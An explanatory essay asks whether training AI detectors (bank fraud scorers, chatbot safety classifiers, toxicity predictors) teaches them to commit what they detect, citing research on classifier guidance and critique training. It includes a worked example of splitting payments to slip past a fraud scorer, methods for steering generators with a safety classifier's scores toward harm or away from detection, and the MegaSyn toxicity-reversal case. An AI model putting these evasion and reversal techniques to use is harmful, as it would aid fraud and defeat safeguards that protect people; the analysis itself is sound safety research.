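# Does training AI to detect wrongdoing also teach it to commit the same wrongdoing?

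## What does it mean for a detector to be able to commit what it detects?

A detector is a machine-learning model that classifies or scores an input according to whether it is an instance of some wrongdoing. Banks use detectors on card payments, software firms use them on code, and AI companies use them on chatbot requests and answers, where they are called safety classifiers. Engineers train a detector on many examples of the wrongdoing and many examples of innocent activity. A model trained on several hundred thousand harmful and harmless texts has learned something about harm. Whether this makes it able to do harm, or inclined to, matters to anyone who builds, buys or regulates such systems.

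*FAA Framework* (2025), a paper on investigating credit card fraud, describes how banks usually detect and investigate it. A set of rules or a predictive model gives each transaction a risk score, a score above some threshold raises an alert, and a human analyst gathers the evidence. If such a model became very good at scoring transactions, could it also commit fraud?

Saying that a detector can commit what it detects could mean three things, each of which can be true without the others. The model may have gained the skill to carry out a fraud if someone asked it to. It may have gained an inclination to commit fraud unprompted. Or it may have gained neither, while its scores still help someone else, such as a thief who tries out payments until one passes.

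### Capability, propensity and access

Capability is what a model can do when it, or someone using it, tries. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that capability comes in degrees and holds only under specific conditions. Propensity is how often a model does something when nobody has asked for it or when it could decline. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) similarly distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do. Bengio and colleagues' glossary defines misalignment as a tendency to use capabilities against human intentions, values or norms, which makes it a propensity. By that definition, a model can be very good at forgery and still be fully aligned.

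Capability and propensity also affect the chance of success differently. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) models capability with a standard formula from testing theory, in which the chance of success on a task is σ(a(θ − b)). Here θ is the subject's skill, b is the task's difficulty, a is the steepness of the curve, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. More skill never lowers the chance of success. For propensities, the paper multiplies a rising curve by a falling one, so success is likely only when the propensity falls within a certain range. Its example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average ($15, against $10 and $5), and a subject can miss it by being too timid or too reckless.

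To measure a leaning, researchers wrote deliberately easy questions, so that a wrong answer would reflect the leaning and not a lack of skill. Tests of detectors need the same care. If a safety classifier produces no usable scam when a tester asks for one, that result alone doesn't show whether the classifier is unable to write one or is declining to.

Access is the data, tools, permissions and opportunities an actor has, as distinct from its skill. A bank's fraud model reads the payment histories of millions of people and writes to a single field in a database. A compliance officer who turns to crime has very different access, with a login, a telephone and colleagues who answer their calls.

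### What training changes

A generator is a model that produces text, code, images or actions. Detectors and generators both consist largely of weights, numbers that determine how an input becomes an output. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the training loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the ones its makers want. Language models first go through pretraining, the largest stage of training, in which they learn to predict the next piece of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

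A fraud scorer small enough to work by hand shows what the loss does and does not push on. This one is invented, weights included. It uses three features of a payment: whether the payee is new to the customer (1 or 0), how many payments the customer has made in the past hour, counting this one, and the amount as a multiple of the customer's usual payment. It computes

z = −6 + 1.5 × (new payee) + 0.8 × (payments this hour) + 0.5 × (amount multiple)

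and converts z into a probability of fraud, p = 1/(1 + e^−z). A single payment of the usual size to a familiar shop gives z = −4.7 and p = 0.009. The fourth payment in an hour, to a new payee, at six times the usual amount, gives z = 1.7 and p = 0.85. With a threshold of 0.5, the scorer flags the second payment and passes the first.

The loss is −ln p for a fraudulent payment and −ln(1 − p) for an honest one, where p is the model's estimated probability of fraud. If the flagged payment was fraud, the loss is 0.17; if it was a customer furnishing a flat, the loss is 1.87. Each training step changes only the weights, moving each one by a small multiple of (y − p) × (that weight's feature), where y is 1 for fraud and 0 for honest. The loss depends only on p and the true label, so becoming better at stealing would not lower it.

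Anyone who has the detector's four trained weights can work out by hand how to evade it. A new payee counts as much as increasing the payment by three times the usual amount. A single payment of twelve times the usual amount to a new payee scores 0.91 and sets off the alert. If a thief splits the same sum into three equal payments within the hour, the payments score 0.15, 0.29 and 0.48, and all three get through.

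But the thief in that example already had a card. The scorer's four numbers don't supply stolen card details, an accomplice whose account will receive the money, or a way to move the money on before the bank freezes it. Training on a million more labelled payments would make the weights more accurate but would not supply any of these. In the terms above, the scorer has no capability for fraud, and propensity does not really apply to it, because a formula that returns a number for every input cannot refuse. It can still help a person who has access.

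### Three kinds of detector

Real detectors are larger than this, and they differ in what they can physically output.

The bank's model is the kind that scores transaction records. Visa's *large transaction models* (2026) describes the traditional version as gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees to score features that engineers have defined in advance. Newer versions use techniques from language models. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the bank Revolut that was pretrained to fill in hidden entries in 24 billion events from 26 million user records. Its designers chose the architecture for classification and scoring "rather than open-ended generation", and fraud detection is one of its yes-or-no tasks. In the simplest set-up, they freeze the model and fit a linear scorer to the list of numbers it computes for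 a customer. For a yes-or-no task, this scorer has the same form as the toy formula, with a much longer list of features, and outputs a probability.

*TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes a Visa research model trained both to flag abnormal transactions and to predict a cardholder's next one, including the merchant, the country and the amount. It predicts the right merchant about 14% of the time and can sample plausible future purchases, so it is a generator of a sort. On Visa's in-house measure of detection, a version trained only to flag abnormal behaviour scored 1.96 times the deployed system, and the combined version scored 2.12 times. The gain depended on how the two tasks were balanced, and the figure fell to 0.18 when every prediction had equal weight. Learning to generate transactions can therefore help a model detect abnormal ones, but this model mostly learned to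 generate the purchases of ordinary customers. A thief might well want a forecast of what the victim would normally buy, but that again makes the model a tool for someone who already has the card.

The next kind of detector is a text classifier that outputs only a label. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) built one to check chatbot answers as they are generated. They took a small open language model and replaced the part that turns its internal state into words with a layer that has two outputs, safe and unsafe. The classifier gives a probability of harm after each token (a word or fragment of a word), and the surrounding software can stop the answer when one token reaches 0.975 or two in a row reach 0.70. Its English training set held 584,575 answers, about a third of them unsafe, and training adjusted the whole network, not just the new layer. Whatever the network learned,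 the released classifier cannot write a sentence. However, its weights and the original language model are both public, so someone could try to reattach the missing part, and only an experiment would show what the resulting model would write.

The first version of this classifier also shows that a detector may score well after learning to recognize dangerous questions but very little about dangerous answers. Lenin and colleagues tested it on pairs of answers to the same question, one safe and one harmful, and it handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. In the training data, nearly every harmful answer was harmful from its first token, so the model could do well by classifying the question alone. It still averaged 72.8 out of 100 on F1, a standard accuracy measure, across six public benchmarks. A second round of training, on matched pairs, raised that average to 83.6.

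The last kind of detector is a language model fine-tuned to write verdicts. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a safety classifier that Alibaba's Qwen Team released in two forms. One has a label-only layer much like HaloGuard's. The other is a chat model, fine-tuned on over 1.19 million examples to reply with a line reading safe, controversial or unsafe, plus a category of harm. Fine-tuning has made verdicts the chat model's likely output, but the model keeps its whole vocabulary and the machinery for writing anything else. It therefore makes sense to ask both whether it has the skill to commit the wrongdoing it detects and whether it is inclined to.

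These questions are also harder to answer, because the model may have had the skill before it was trained as a detector. To get harmful answers for training, the Qwen Team used models that had been through pretraining but not safety training, since safety-trained models rarely produce such text. Some models could therefore write harmful text before the detector existed. If the model that writes verdicts can also write a phishing email, its detection training may have contributed nothing to that ability.

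### Two intuitions

According to an old idea, you must think like a thief to catch one. The security writer Bruce Schneier gives the classic version in *The Security Mindset* (2008), where he says that good security professionals cannot enter a shop without noticing how they might shoplift. Another of his examples is a toy ant farm that came with a card to send off for live ants. A friend was surprised that ants could come by post, but Schneier was struck that the company would send a tube of them to any address a stranger wrote down. If detection at its best consists of seeing the opening a wrongdoer would use, then a good detector already has most of what it needs to plan the wrongdoing.

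Adam Shostack, who writes on software security, has for years disputed the advice that defenders should think like attackers. *Think Like An Attacker?* (2014), on the Shostack + Friends Blog, argues that most people have no idea how an attacker spends the day or approaches a problem, so telling them to think like one gives them nothing to act on. A later post, *"Think Like an Attacker" is an opt-in mistake*, grants that defenders should pay attention to what real attackers do, but denies that they must "walk a mile in their shoes". The argument is about advice to people, but it also fits the toy scorer rather well, which catches thieves with four numbers and no theory of theft.

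A machine-learning experiment supports the rival intuition that recognising is easier than doing. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to tell whether a proposed route through a network visits every point exactly once and returns to its start. Such routes are easy to check but generally hard to find. They scored each answer as β ln(π/π₀), where π is the probability that the trained model would write that answer, π₀ is the probability before training, and β is a constant. Raising the score of a correct route therefore means making the model more likely to write it, which ought to favour the view that a detector can commit what it detects. However, the model judged 99.3% of unseen cases correctly but could not generate a single correct route.

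Under the formula, a gap of δ between the scores of right and wrong answers requires only that the probability of right answers grow by a factor of e^(δ/β). If that factor is ten and the model began with one chance in a billion of writing a correct route, it ends with one in a hundred million. The model can then clearly tell correct routes from incorrect ones but will still almost never write a correct one. This argument applies only where the starting chance is tiny, which is not true of much wrongdoing. Nearly any modern language model can write a passable scam email, for example.

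In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on sentences stating invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. At every stage, they tested whether the models could confirm a fact and whether they could produce it. The models always learned to confirm facts first. With enough exposure, their ability to produce them usually caught up, though in one of the smaller models it never did. Later training on unrelated facts also destroyed the ability to produce much faster than the ability to confirm. So recognition is easier than production, but in many cases it is also an earlier stage in learning to produce. However, these models learned by predicting sentences that contained the answers, and training a detector only on labels does much less to teach it to write anything.

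Davidson and colleagues also divide gaps of this kind into factual, computational and aesthetic ones, and wrongdoing probably spans all three. Knowing which chemical to buy is a matter of fact, breaking into a server is closer to computation, and telling a convincing lie is closer to taste. There is no strong reason to expect the same answer for all three. Where a detector exists, the gap is never absolute. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that any checker can be turned into a producer by proposing candidates and testing each one, though the search takes extra work.

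To test whether learning to detect wrongdoing also teaches a model to commit it, researchers could train one copy of a base model to detect a kind of wrongdoing and another copy on an equal amount of unrelated labelling. They would then have both copies attempt the wrongdoing, with any refusals removed. If the detection-trained copy succeeds more often, detection training taught the skill. If it gets better at detection but succeeds no more often than the other copy, the training improved its ability to recognise the wrongdoing but not to commit it. Researchers could test the models' inclination to do wrong by comparing the two copies on ordinary tasks where nobody asks for harm. Showing that models good at detecting wrongdoing are also good at committing it would not be enough, because larger and better-trained models tend to be good at both.

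Nobody can run the experiment on the toy scorer, because the scorer has no way to attempt anything. The only questions left about it are who can see its scores and how many tries those people get.

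## Can a detector be used in reverse to produce what it detects?

Anyone who can see a detector's scores and has enough tries can use it to produce what it detects. They pair the detector with a separate source of candidates, such as a language model, an image generator or a list of molecules, and use the scores to decide which candidates to keep or how to change them. The detector's weights stay fixed, so it learns nothing new, but the pair can produce things that the detector alone could not.

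Chemists who design drugs by computer routinely use detectors to produce what they detect. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Chemistry* (Saeed, Hotchkiss and colleagues, 2023) summarises a 2022 workshop at which Connor Coley of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described two ways of doing this. In virtual screening, a program scores a large ready-made library of molecules, and the best ones go on to laboratory tests. This is filtering, because the detector scores only finished candidates. In generation, a model proposes molecules, estimates how well each would work, and revises its own rules so that later proposals score higher. Here the score influences what the model makes, which is a form of guidance.

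### Filtering

Suppose a source produces 10,000 candidates, and 1% of them are targets, meaning what the person wants. A detector that catches 90% of the targets and wrongly flags 5% of everything else will flag 90 of the 100 targets and 495 of the 9,900 other candidates. About 15% of the 585 flagged items are targets, and the source has produced about 111 candidates for each target flagged.

The detector discards a tenth of the good candidates, so the source must produce more than the 100 candidates per target it would need without the detector. But the number of items the person must examine for each target found falls from 100 to 6.5. That saves a lot of work if each examination takes a week in a laboratory, but little if a glance is enough, as it might be for a scam email.

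The same calculation is easier to reuse with odds. A flag multiplies the odds that a candidate is a target by 0.90/0.05, or 18, so odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99. If only one candidate in a million is a target, the multiplier is still 18, but the person now needs about 1.1 million candidates per hit and must sort through about 55,000 false alarms to find it. If the source never produces the target, the detector still flags 500 of the 10,000 candidates, but all of them are false alarms.

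Someone who can generate many candidates can make up for a poor detector by raising its threshold. If 1% of candidates are targets, and the stricter detector catches only half of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other candidates, then 83% of the flagged candidates are targets. Finding each target takes about 200 candidates, which hardly matters when they are very easy to generate.

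In computational chemistry, checking a candidate molecule with a predictor takes almost no computing time. For *SyntheMol-RL*, a 2026 paper on designing antibiotics, researchers sampled 21 million molecules from two virtual libraries that together hold 47 billion. Running predictors of antibacterial activity and solubility on the whole sample took about seven days on a single graphics processor, or roughly 35 molecules a second. The predictors only ranked molecules that the libraries supplied, and someone still had to make and test any that looked promising.

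### Guidance

Guidance rests on a form of Bayes' rule:

p(x|y) ∝ p(x) p(y|x)

Here x is a candidate and y is the statement that x has the property the detector looks for. The first term on the right, p(x), is how often the source would produce x without guidance. The second, p(y|x), is the detector's estimate of the probability that x has the property. Their product, rescaled so that the total over all candidates is one, gives p(x|y), which is how often a perfectly guided source would produce x. All the information about what candidates look like and which are plausible comes from the source, and the detector adds a preference among them.

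*FUDGE* (2021) applies this to text one token at a time. A large language model gives each possible next token a probability, and a small classifier estimates the probability that the finished text will have some attribute, such as formality, if that token comes next. The software multiplies the two. The invented example below shows this for a formal greeting. The last column squares the classifier's number before multiplying, using the adjustable exponent described in *Prompt Compression and Contrastive Conditioning for Controllability and Toxicity Reduction* (2022).

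| Next word | Language model alone | Classifier's probability of "formal" | Guided | Guided, classifier squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hey | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Hello | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Greetings | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The classifier has made the least likely greeting the most likely, although it cannot write any of the greetings itself. If the language model gave "Salutations" a probability of zero, a classifier score of 0.99 would leave it at zero. Real language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, but a very small probability at each step of a long text has much the same effect.

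The classifier can be very small. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) steered a frozen language model towards topics and sentiments using classifiers with as little as a hundred-thousandth of the model's parameters. It shifted the model's internal activations in the direction that raised the classifier's score. *Diffusion Guided Language Modeling* (Lovelace, Kishore and colleagues, 2024) reduced the work of controlling a new attribute to training one logistic regression classifier, which has the same form as the four-weight payment scorer. The classifier doesn't write the text itself. It guides a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps, to draft a rough internal plan that a language model then turns into sentences.

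Most of this work aimed to give text harmless attributes or make it less toxic. However, *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic* (2023) includes a case in which researchers used a classifier built to spot AI-written text to help a language model evade detection. They steered the model away from whatever the classifier flagged, so that the output looked more like human writing. Scoring every possible next token would have taken too long, so they ran the classifier only on the tokens to which the language model gave the highest probabilities, and all of the evasive text was drawn from those tokens.

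That example aims for a low score, and a wrongdoer will often want one too, because banks stop the payments that a fraud model scores highly. In the filtering example, keeping the unflagged candidates would rarely yield a target, since only 10 of those 9,415 are targets. But if a source produced only the wrongdoing, one attempt in ten would get past the detector. Someone can therefore use a detector to pick out harmful outputs from a source that only sometimes produces them. To evade the detector, they need a source that produces harm reliably, and they can then use the detector to see which attempts will get through.

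HaloGuard, by Lenin and colleagues, gives a probability of harm after each token, which is roughly what token-by-token guidance requires. Someone could in principle use these probabilities to steer a language model towards harm or away from being caught. An outsider needs only the classifier's verdicts for filtering, but needs its weights for the methods that nudge activations, so what a developer shares affects which methods an outsider can use.

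### Generators that contain their own detector

Dividing both sides of the formula by p(x) gives p(y|x) ∝ p(x|y)/p(x). So a model that can generate both ordinary candidates and candidates of a particular kind can also detect that kind, by comparing how likely it is to produce a given x in each mode. *GeDi* (2020) takes a language model that can write under opposite labels, classifies text by comparing its probability under each label, and uses the classification to guide a different language model.

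It is easier to turn a generator into a detector than the reverse. Dividing the generator's probability of x with the label by its probability of x without the label gives a detector. Going the other way also requires p(x), which can't be derived from the detector alone.

*InfSplign* (2025) recounts how Dhariwal and Nichol used an image classifier to guide diffusion models in 2021. At each step, they moved the image partly in the direction given by the diffusion model and partly in the direction that raised the classifier's score. The two directions add because taking logarithms turns the product in Bayes' rule into a sum. The same year, Ho and colleagues removed the need for a classifier by training one model to remove noise both with and without a label or text prompt, then exaggerating the difference between its two predictions. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with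 Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) calls this classifier-free method the de facto standard for controllable text-to-image generation, and notes that an external classifier's gradient can push images away from the distribution the generator learned.

For many kinds of wrongdoing, using a detector to produce examples would be roundabout. If an open model will write a convincing scam email when asked, it doesn't need a detector to guide it. A detector adds more when the wanted property is hard to put into words, or when the generator was never trained with labels for it.

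Researchers have kept external scorers for those cases, mostly reward models, which score outputs by how much people would like them. *Steepest Guidance* (2026) steers a frozen image generator towards a reward in small local steps and works with rewards of very general form. Classifier-free guidance takes little compute but cannot target a reward, while following a reward's gradient directly is slow. *RadAG* (2026) instead uses that gradient to disturb the generator's attention, the part of the network that determines which pieces of the input affect one another, to make its prediction worse. It then pushes the image away from that prediction. Across several model sizes and rewards, it achieved higher reward than earlier guidance methods for the same generation time.

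*Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance* (2025) starts with a generator that has already been fine-tuned towards a reward. It blends that generator's predictions with the original's and lets the user adjust the strength of the effect, even beyond the level used in training. The mathematics works whether or not the reward measures something good, so someone could use a detector of wrongdoing as the reward model, provided the generator could produce what the detector detects.

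### Images from a classifier alone

In the systems above, the generator is usually far more capable than the detector. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) tested what a classifier could do with almost no generator.

Training normally adjusts a network's weights while the input stays fixed. Researchers instead kept the weights fixed and adjusted each image's pixels step by step to raise the network's score for a chosen class. The starting images were random draws from a normal distribution fitted to real photographs of that class, so they showed little more than its typical colours and rough layout. This process produced recognisable pictures, even though the network had been trained only to classify photographs.

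The method depended on how they trained the classifier. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training images. They used adversarial training, which minimises the worst loss that any small change to each image could cause:

minimise E[ max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y) ]

Here L is the loss, δ is a change to the image x, Δ is the set of small changes allowed, y is the correct label and E is the average over the training data. A network trained this way cannot rely on faint patterns that a small change would erase, so raising its score for "zebra" usually requires adding stripes to the image.

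This complicates the idea that a detector only chooses among things somebody else has made. The starting images contained no fine detail, so the detail in the finished pictures came through the classifier. It gave a direction of change for every pixel, recomputed at every step, and together these changes can add up to most of a picture. Yet the classifier labelled only 45% of test photographs correctly, with 1,000 classes to choose from. A mediocre detector may therefore be quite usable in reverse, and its benchmark accuracy is a poor guide to whether it is.

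Still, the pictures were less good than one measure suggested. The Inception Score is higher when another classifier labels images with confidence. Santurkar and colleagues' images of 1,000 classes scored 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, then a leading generative adversarial network (a generator trained against a detector), and 332 for real photographs. But they did worse than BigGAN on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares a whole set of generated images with real ones and is better when lower. They scored 36.0 and BigGAN scored 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues attribute the gap to their pictures being "essentially adversarial examples", inputs built to make a classifier confident. Such inputs tend to fool other classifiers too, which inflates any measure based on a classifier's confidence.

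### When a high score means little

The same procedure fails with an ordinary classifier. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) reports that raising a non-robust classifier's score produces "imperceptible and meaningless modifications". The classifier's score for "zebra" can rise to near certainty even though the picture looks unchanged to a person.

The payment scorer fails in a cruder way. Its output rises by fixed amounts with each extra payment and each increase in size, so a search for the highest score reaches 500 payments in an hour, each a thousand times the customer's usual amount. The scorer gives this a probability of fraud indistinguishable from 1, although no thief would attempt it and no card would allow it. The formula was fitted to payments that people make, so it can be accurate only for payments like those.

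Filtering can go wrong too, though less easily, because the candidates still come from the source. Suppose a detector gives a score above 0.999 to half of all targets and, mistakenly, to one in 100,000 other candidates. If targets make up 1% of the source's output, 99.8% of the items with these scores are real targets. If they make up only one in ten million, about 0.5% are, even though the scores look the same. Guidance makes this worse because it moves towards high scores, and false positives may be much easier to reach than targets.

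A detector may also have learned the wrong thing. Santurkar and colleagues used a classifier trained only on horses and zebras to turn pictures of horses into pictures of zebras. One version altered the background instead, presumably because zebras tend to be photographed on different ground. The first version of HaloGuard had a similar weakness because it mostly recognised dangerous questions. Steering a language model towards high HaloGuard scores would probably have produced text on alarming subjects that was not especially useful to a criminal.

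Anyone who uses a detector in reverse needs to check the results with something that wasn't part of the search. A person can look at a picture, and a stolen-card payment can be checked by whether the bank lets it through. A molecule has to be tested in a laboratory, which was not done in the best-known case of a reversed detector.

### The toxicity predictor

In 2022 Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and colleagues published an experiment with software from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small US company that looks for treatments for rare and neglected diseases. The organizers of a Swiss security conference had invited the company to speak about how its technology might be misused, a question the staff had never considered.

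The software, MegaSyn, generates new molecules and scores them with predictors. *Enhanced Antiviral Activity of Novel Umifenovir Derivatives against SARS-CoV-2* describes an ordinary medical use of it. Researchers trained a classifier on 506 molecules, 72 of them active against the virus that causes COVID-19. MegaSyn used this classifier to produce 200 designs, starting from one promising compound, and the researchers picked two to make and test.

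Drug designers also want to avoid poisons, so MegaSyn normally scores a molecule as roughly its predicted usefulness minus its predicted toxicity. For the experiment, the team changed the minus to a plus. The generator then produced 40,000 molecules in six hours, including a known nerve agent, related known compounds and thousands of others that looked similar, according to Saeed and colleagues' account of Ekins's talk at the workshop. Urbina said in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* that the work "wasn't any different from something we had done before". The team withheld operational details when it published.

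Nobody made or tested any of the molecules. The software predicted that some of the new structures would be more toxic than known chemical weapons, but that prediction came from the same kind of model that had steered the search. This is similar to judging Santurkar and colleagues' pictures by a classifier's confidence. The better evidence is that the search also produced known weapons, which the team says were not in the training data. This partial outside check shows that the search reached a region where some molecules really are deadly, but not what share of the 40,000 are.

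*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of computational drug design, makes a similar distinction. It interprets the experiment as showing how easily someone can redirect such a search and how much the search then finds, not that the structures are toxic. It adds that the danger comes from the ease of redirection and does not depend on the toxicity of these particular molecules. This seems only half right. The ease is worrying because the search rediscovered known weapons. If high scores had marked only molecules that fool the predictor, redirecting the search would have been easy but harmless.

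Sources disagree about how far to trust the scores. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an expert report for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), cites a system that averaged 87% balanced accuracy across nine kinds of toxicity test. Repeated animal tests agreed with one another only 81% of the time. *A primer on why computational predictive toxicology is hard*, posted on the forum LessWrong, describes toxicology as one of the few areas of biology where machine learning has made much less progress than elsewhere.

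A model can have high balanced accuracy even when most of the molecules it flags lack the wanted property. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of toxic substances and the share of safe ones that a model correctly identifies. If both shares were 87%, and 1% of a generator's output had the wanted property, only about 6% of the flagged molecules would have it. This assumes the model is as accurate on unfamiliar molecules as on familiar ones, which is unlikely.

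Several chemists thought the experiment had attracted too much alarm. At the workshop where Ekins presented it, Coley said the concern was obvious but "should not be overblown". Coley argued that a model's predictions are uncertain and depend on whether a molecule resembles the ones the model learned from. Software for planning how to make a molecule also works well for drug-like compounds but poorly for nerve agents. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) went further, arguing that anyone in the field already knew an algorithm for lowering toxicity would also raise it, and that no model can reliably predict whether a molecule is practical to make. The post adds that a weapon has to meet requirements that a toxicity score doesn't measure, and that existing weapons are lethal enough that there is little reason to want new ones. Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions*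 argues that the obstacles between a design and a finished product partly explain why AI alone has not delivered miracle drugs, and that they would also slow down a poisoner.

The claim that reversal is trivial holds up well. *Magicmol*, a paper on a different molecule generator, reversed the training signal to generate molecules that are hard to make. The purpose was innocent: programs that estimate how hard a molecule is to make need examples of both easy and hard ones, and only about 7% of the paper's data counted as hard. Such easy reversal is hardly reassuring in itself, and the reassurance in these replies comes almost entirely from the difficulty of turning a design into a substance.

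The OPCW report expresses more concern, partly because it predicts that difficulty will shrink. It warns that public prediction tools could let people with limited training search for harmful compounds without any traceable laboratory work. It also describes automated laboratories that accept work remotely and could eventually do some of the work that now requires a skilled chemist. Von Csefalvay's post does not consider such laboratories. At present, though, the people a toxicity score would help most in choosing a molecule are also the least able to synthesize it.

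In the drug experiment, the predictor guided the search and the generator proposed molecules, but nobody made them in a laboratory. Generated text needs much less further work before it can be used. A scam email is complete once a language model has written it, so if a detector is used to pick the best of a thousand drafts, the result is ready to send. The sender still needs a list of addresses and an account to receive the money.

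## Does learning to find faults make a model better at producing the work itself?

In the drug experiment, the predictor and the generator were separate models, so what the predictor learned could not affect the generator's proposals until someone connected the two. But a language model uses the same weights to judge and to write, so training it to find faults could change what it writes, even if nobody uses its verdicts. Researchers have tested this mostly on mathematics, where a program can check the final answer.

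### Training on written critiques

In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) started with 50,000 questions and answers from educational websites, mostly on mathematics and science. About half of the answers were wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a critique of each answer, and the researchers trained models to produce that critique when given the question and answer. Ordinary fine-tuning would have trained the models to produce the answer when given the question.

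They compared this with three kinds of imitation, each using 50,000 examples. One group of models learned to copy the website answers, a second to copy answers that GPT-4o had judged correct, and a third to copy answers that GPT-4o had written. All the models had about 7 billion parameters and were tested on six mathematics benchmarks, where they answered questions without critiquing anything. The table gives the average percentage correct.

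| Base model | Before training | Best imitation | Critique training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3 | 24.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4 | 38.2 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 50.4 | 57.1 |

Critique training beat the best imitation training by 3.5 to 10.4 points. The extra length of the critiques explains little of this, since the last model still scored 55.2 when trained on critiques about as long as ordinary answers. The critiques also didn't have to be especially good. The researchers found mistakes in about a fifth of the 50 they read, and training on critiques from the weaker GPT-4o-mini still gave a score of 52.0.

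However, if GPT-4o's critique of a proof explains why a step fails and works out the right one, a model that learns to write the critique also practises correct mathematics. Comparing this model with one that learned to copy GPT-4o's own answers controls for the quality of the teacher, but it can't show that learning to find faults is what helped.

A later test gives some reason to doubt that critique training made the model a better solver by improving its judgment. In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had the critique-trained Qwen2.5-Math model help choose among 16 answers to each question. The choices were right 55.6% of the time with answers from a small solver and 61.7% with answers from a larger one. This was no better than taking the most common answer without a judge, which was right 55.7% and 61.8% of the time. If better judgment were the reason the model had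 become so much better at solving problems, its judgments would probably have helped here too.

### Training on verdicts alone

A cleaner test rewards the model for its verdict without giving it a critique to copy. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on three sizes of Qwen2.5 in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. Each model attempted mathematics problems, and a program marked the answers. The model then saw a problem with one of its own answers and earned a reward for correctly saying whether the answer was right. The training method was reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded responses more likely. A second copy of each model trained for the same number of steps but earned its reward for solving the problems.

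The table shows how well both copies solved problems on six benchmarks, and how well they judged solutions written by a different model. All figures are percentages.

| Model size | Solving, after training to solve | Solving, after training to judge | Judging, untrained | Judging, after training to solve | Judging, after training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2 | 21.7 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
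| 3 billion | 28.5 | 29.5 | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7 billion | 38.9 | 38.4 | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

The models trained only to judge solved problems about as well as those trained to solve them. Chen and colleagues conclude that the transfer runs mostly in this direction, because training to solve did little for judging. That holds for the two smaller models, one of which became worse at judging. In the largest, training to solve raised judging scores by 4.4 points, nearly as much as the 5.0 points from training to judge. The imbalance may therefore be specific to small models, and all three are very small by 2026 standards.

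The comparison also leaves out how well the models solved problems before any training. The paper gives that figure only for the smallest model, in a test that scored the most common of its several answers to each problem. On the benchmark MATH500, that model scored 52.2% before training, 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to judge. Across the four benchmarks in that test, training to judge added between 0 and 3.4 points. Training to judge therefore helped, but training to solve, which it matched, had not added much either.

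The models most likely improved because they became better at catching their own mistakes. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into unfinished solutions to 1,545 problems, then asked each model to continue them. The judge-trained model recovered significantly more often than the untrained and solve-trained ones. Its answers were also much shorter. At the largest model size, they averaged 1,152 tokens across the six benchmarks, compared with 4,458 for the solve-trained model.

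The models' starting abilities may explain why this result differs from that of Razin and colleagues, whose model judged routes almost perfectly but never produced a correct one. Chen and colleagues threw out every problem for which all of the model's attempts were wrong, so their training improved something the model could already do some of the time. The route-finding model started with almost no chance of success.

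Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, found a similar effect with questions about images. They trained a model on 40,000 pairs of answers, with nine-tenths of the reward for picking the better answer and one-tenth for reasoning in a set format first. They rewarded a control model for the format alone. On video questions, the score rose from 46.3 to 49.5 with the format reward and to 53.2 with the full reward, so nearly half of the gain came from learning to think before answering. On general questions about pictures, the format reward lowered the score from 58.6 to 57.4 while the full reward raised it to 60.7, so learning to pick the better answer had evidently taught the model to look at pictures more carefully.

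When the same researchers trained the model to imitate written critiques, its scores on general picture questions fell to about 57. The large gains in *Critique Fine-Tuning* may therefore be specific to mathematics or to the models it used. In programming, *Critique-Coder* (2025) reports that a model trained on both critiques and solutions scored 2.4 points higher on a coding benchmark than one trained only on solutions, but that training only on critiques did worse than training only on solutions.

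In the experiments with a verdict reward, the model wrote out its reasoning before its verdict, and the reward made useful reasoning more likely. The label-only classifier HaloGuard doesn't write out reasoning, so learning to judge can't make it better at producing the work in this way.

### From faulty proofs to fraud

All of these models became better at producing work that passes the check. A mathematics critic learned to write correct solutions, but none of these experiments measured whether it could also write more convincing wrong ones. For detection training to teach wrongdoing, a fraud detector would have to become better at committing fraud, which is a different kind of transfer.

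In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, models trained to copy the unfiltered website answers did worse on average than untrained models in all three cases, while models trained to criticise those same answers did much better. In critique training, the flawed answer is part of the input and the loss counts only the words of the critique, so nothing pushes the model to write the flawed answer. By direct analogy, a model trained to explain what is wrong with fake invoices would become better at writing genuine ones, which poses little danger.

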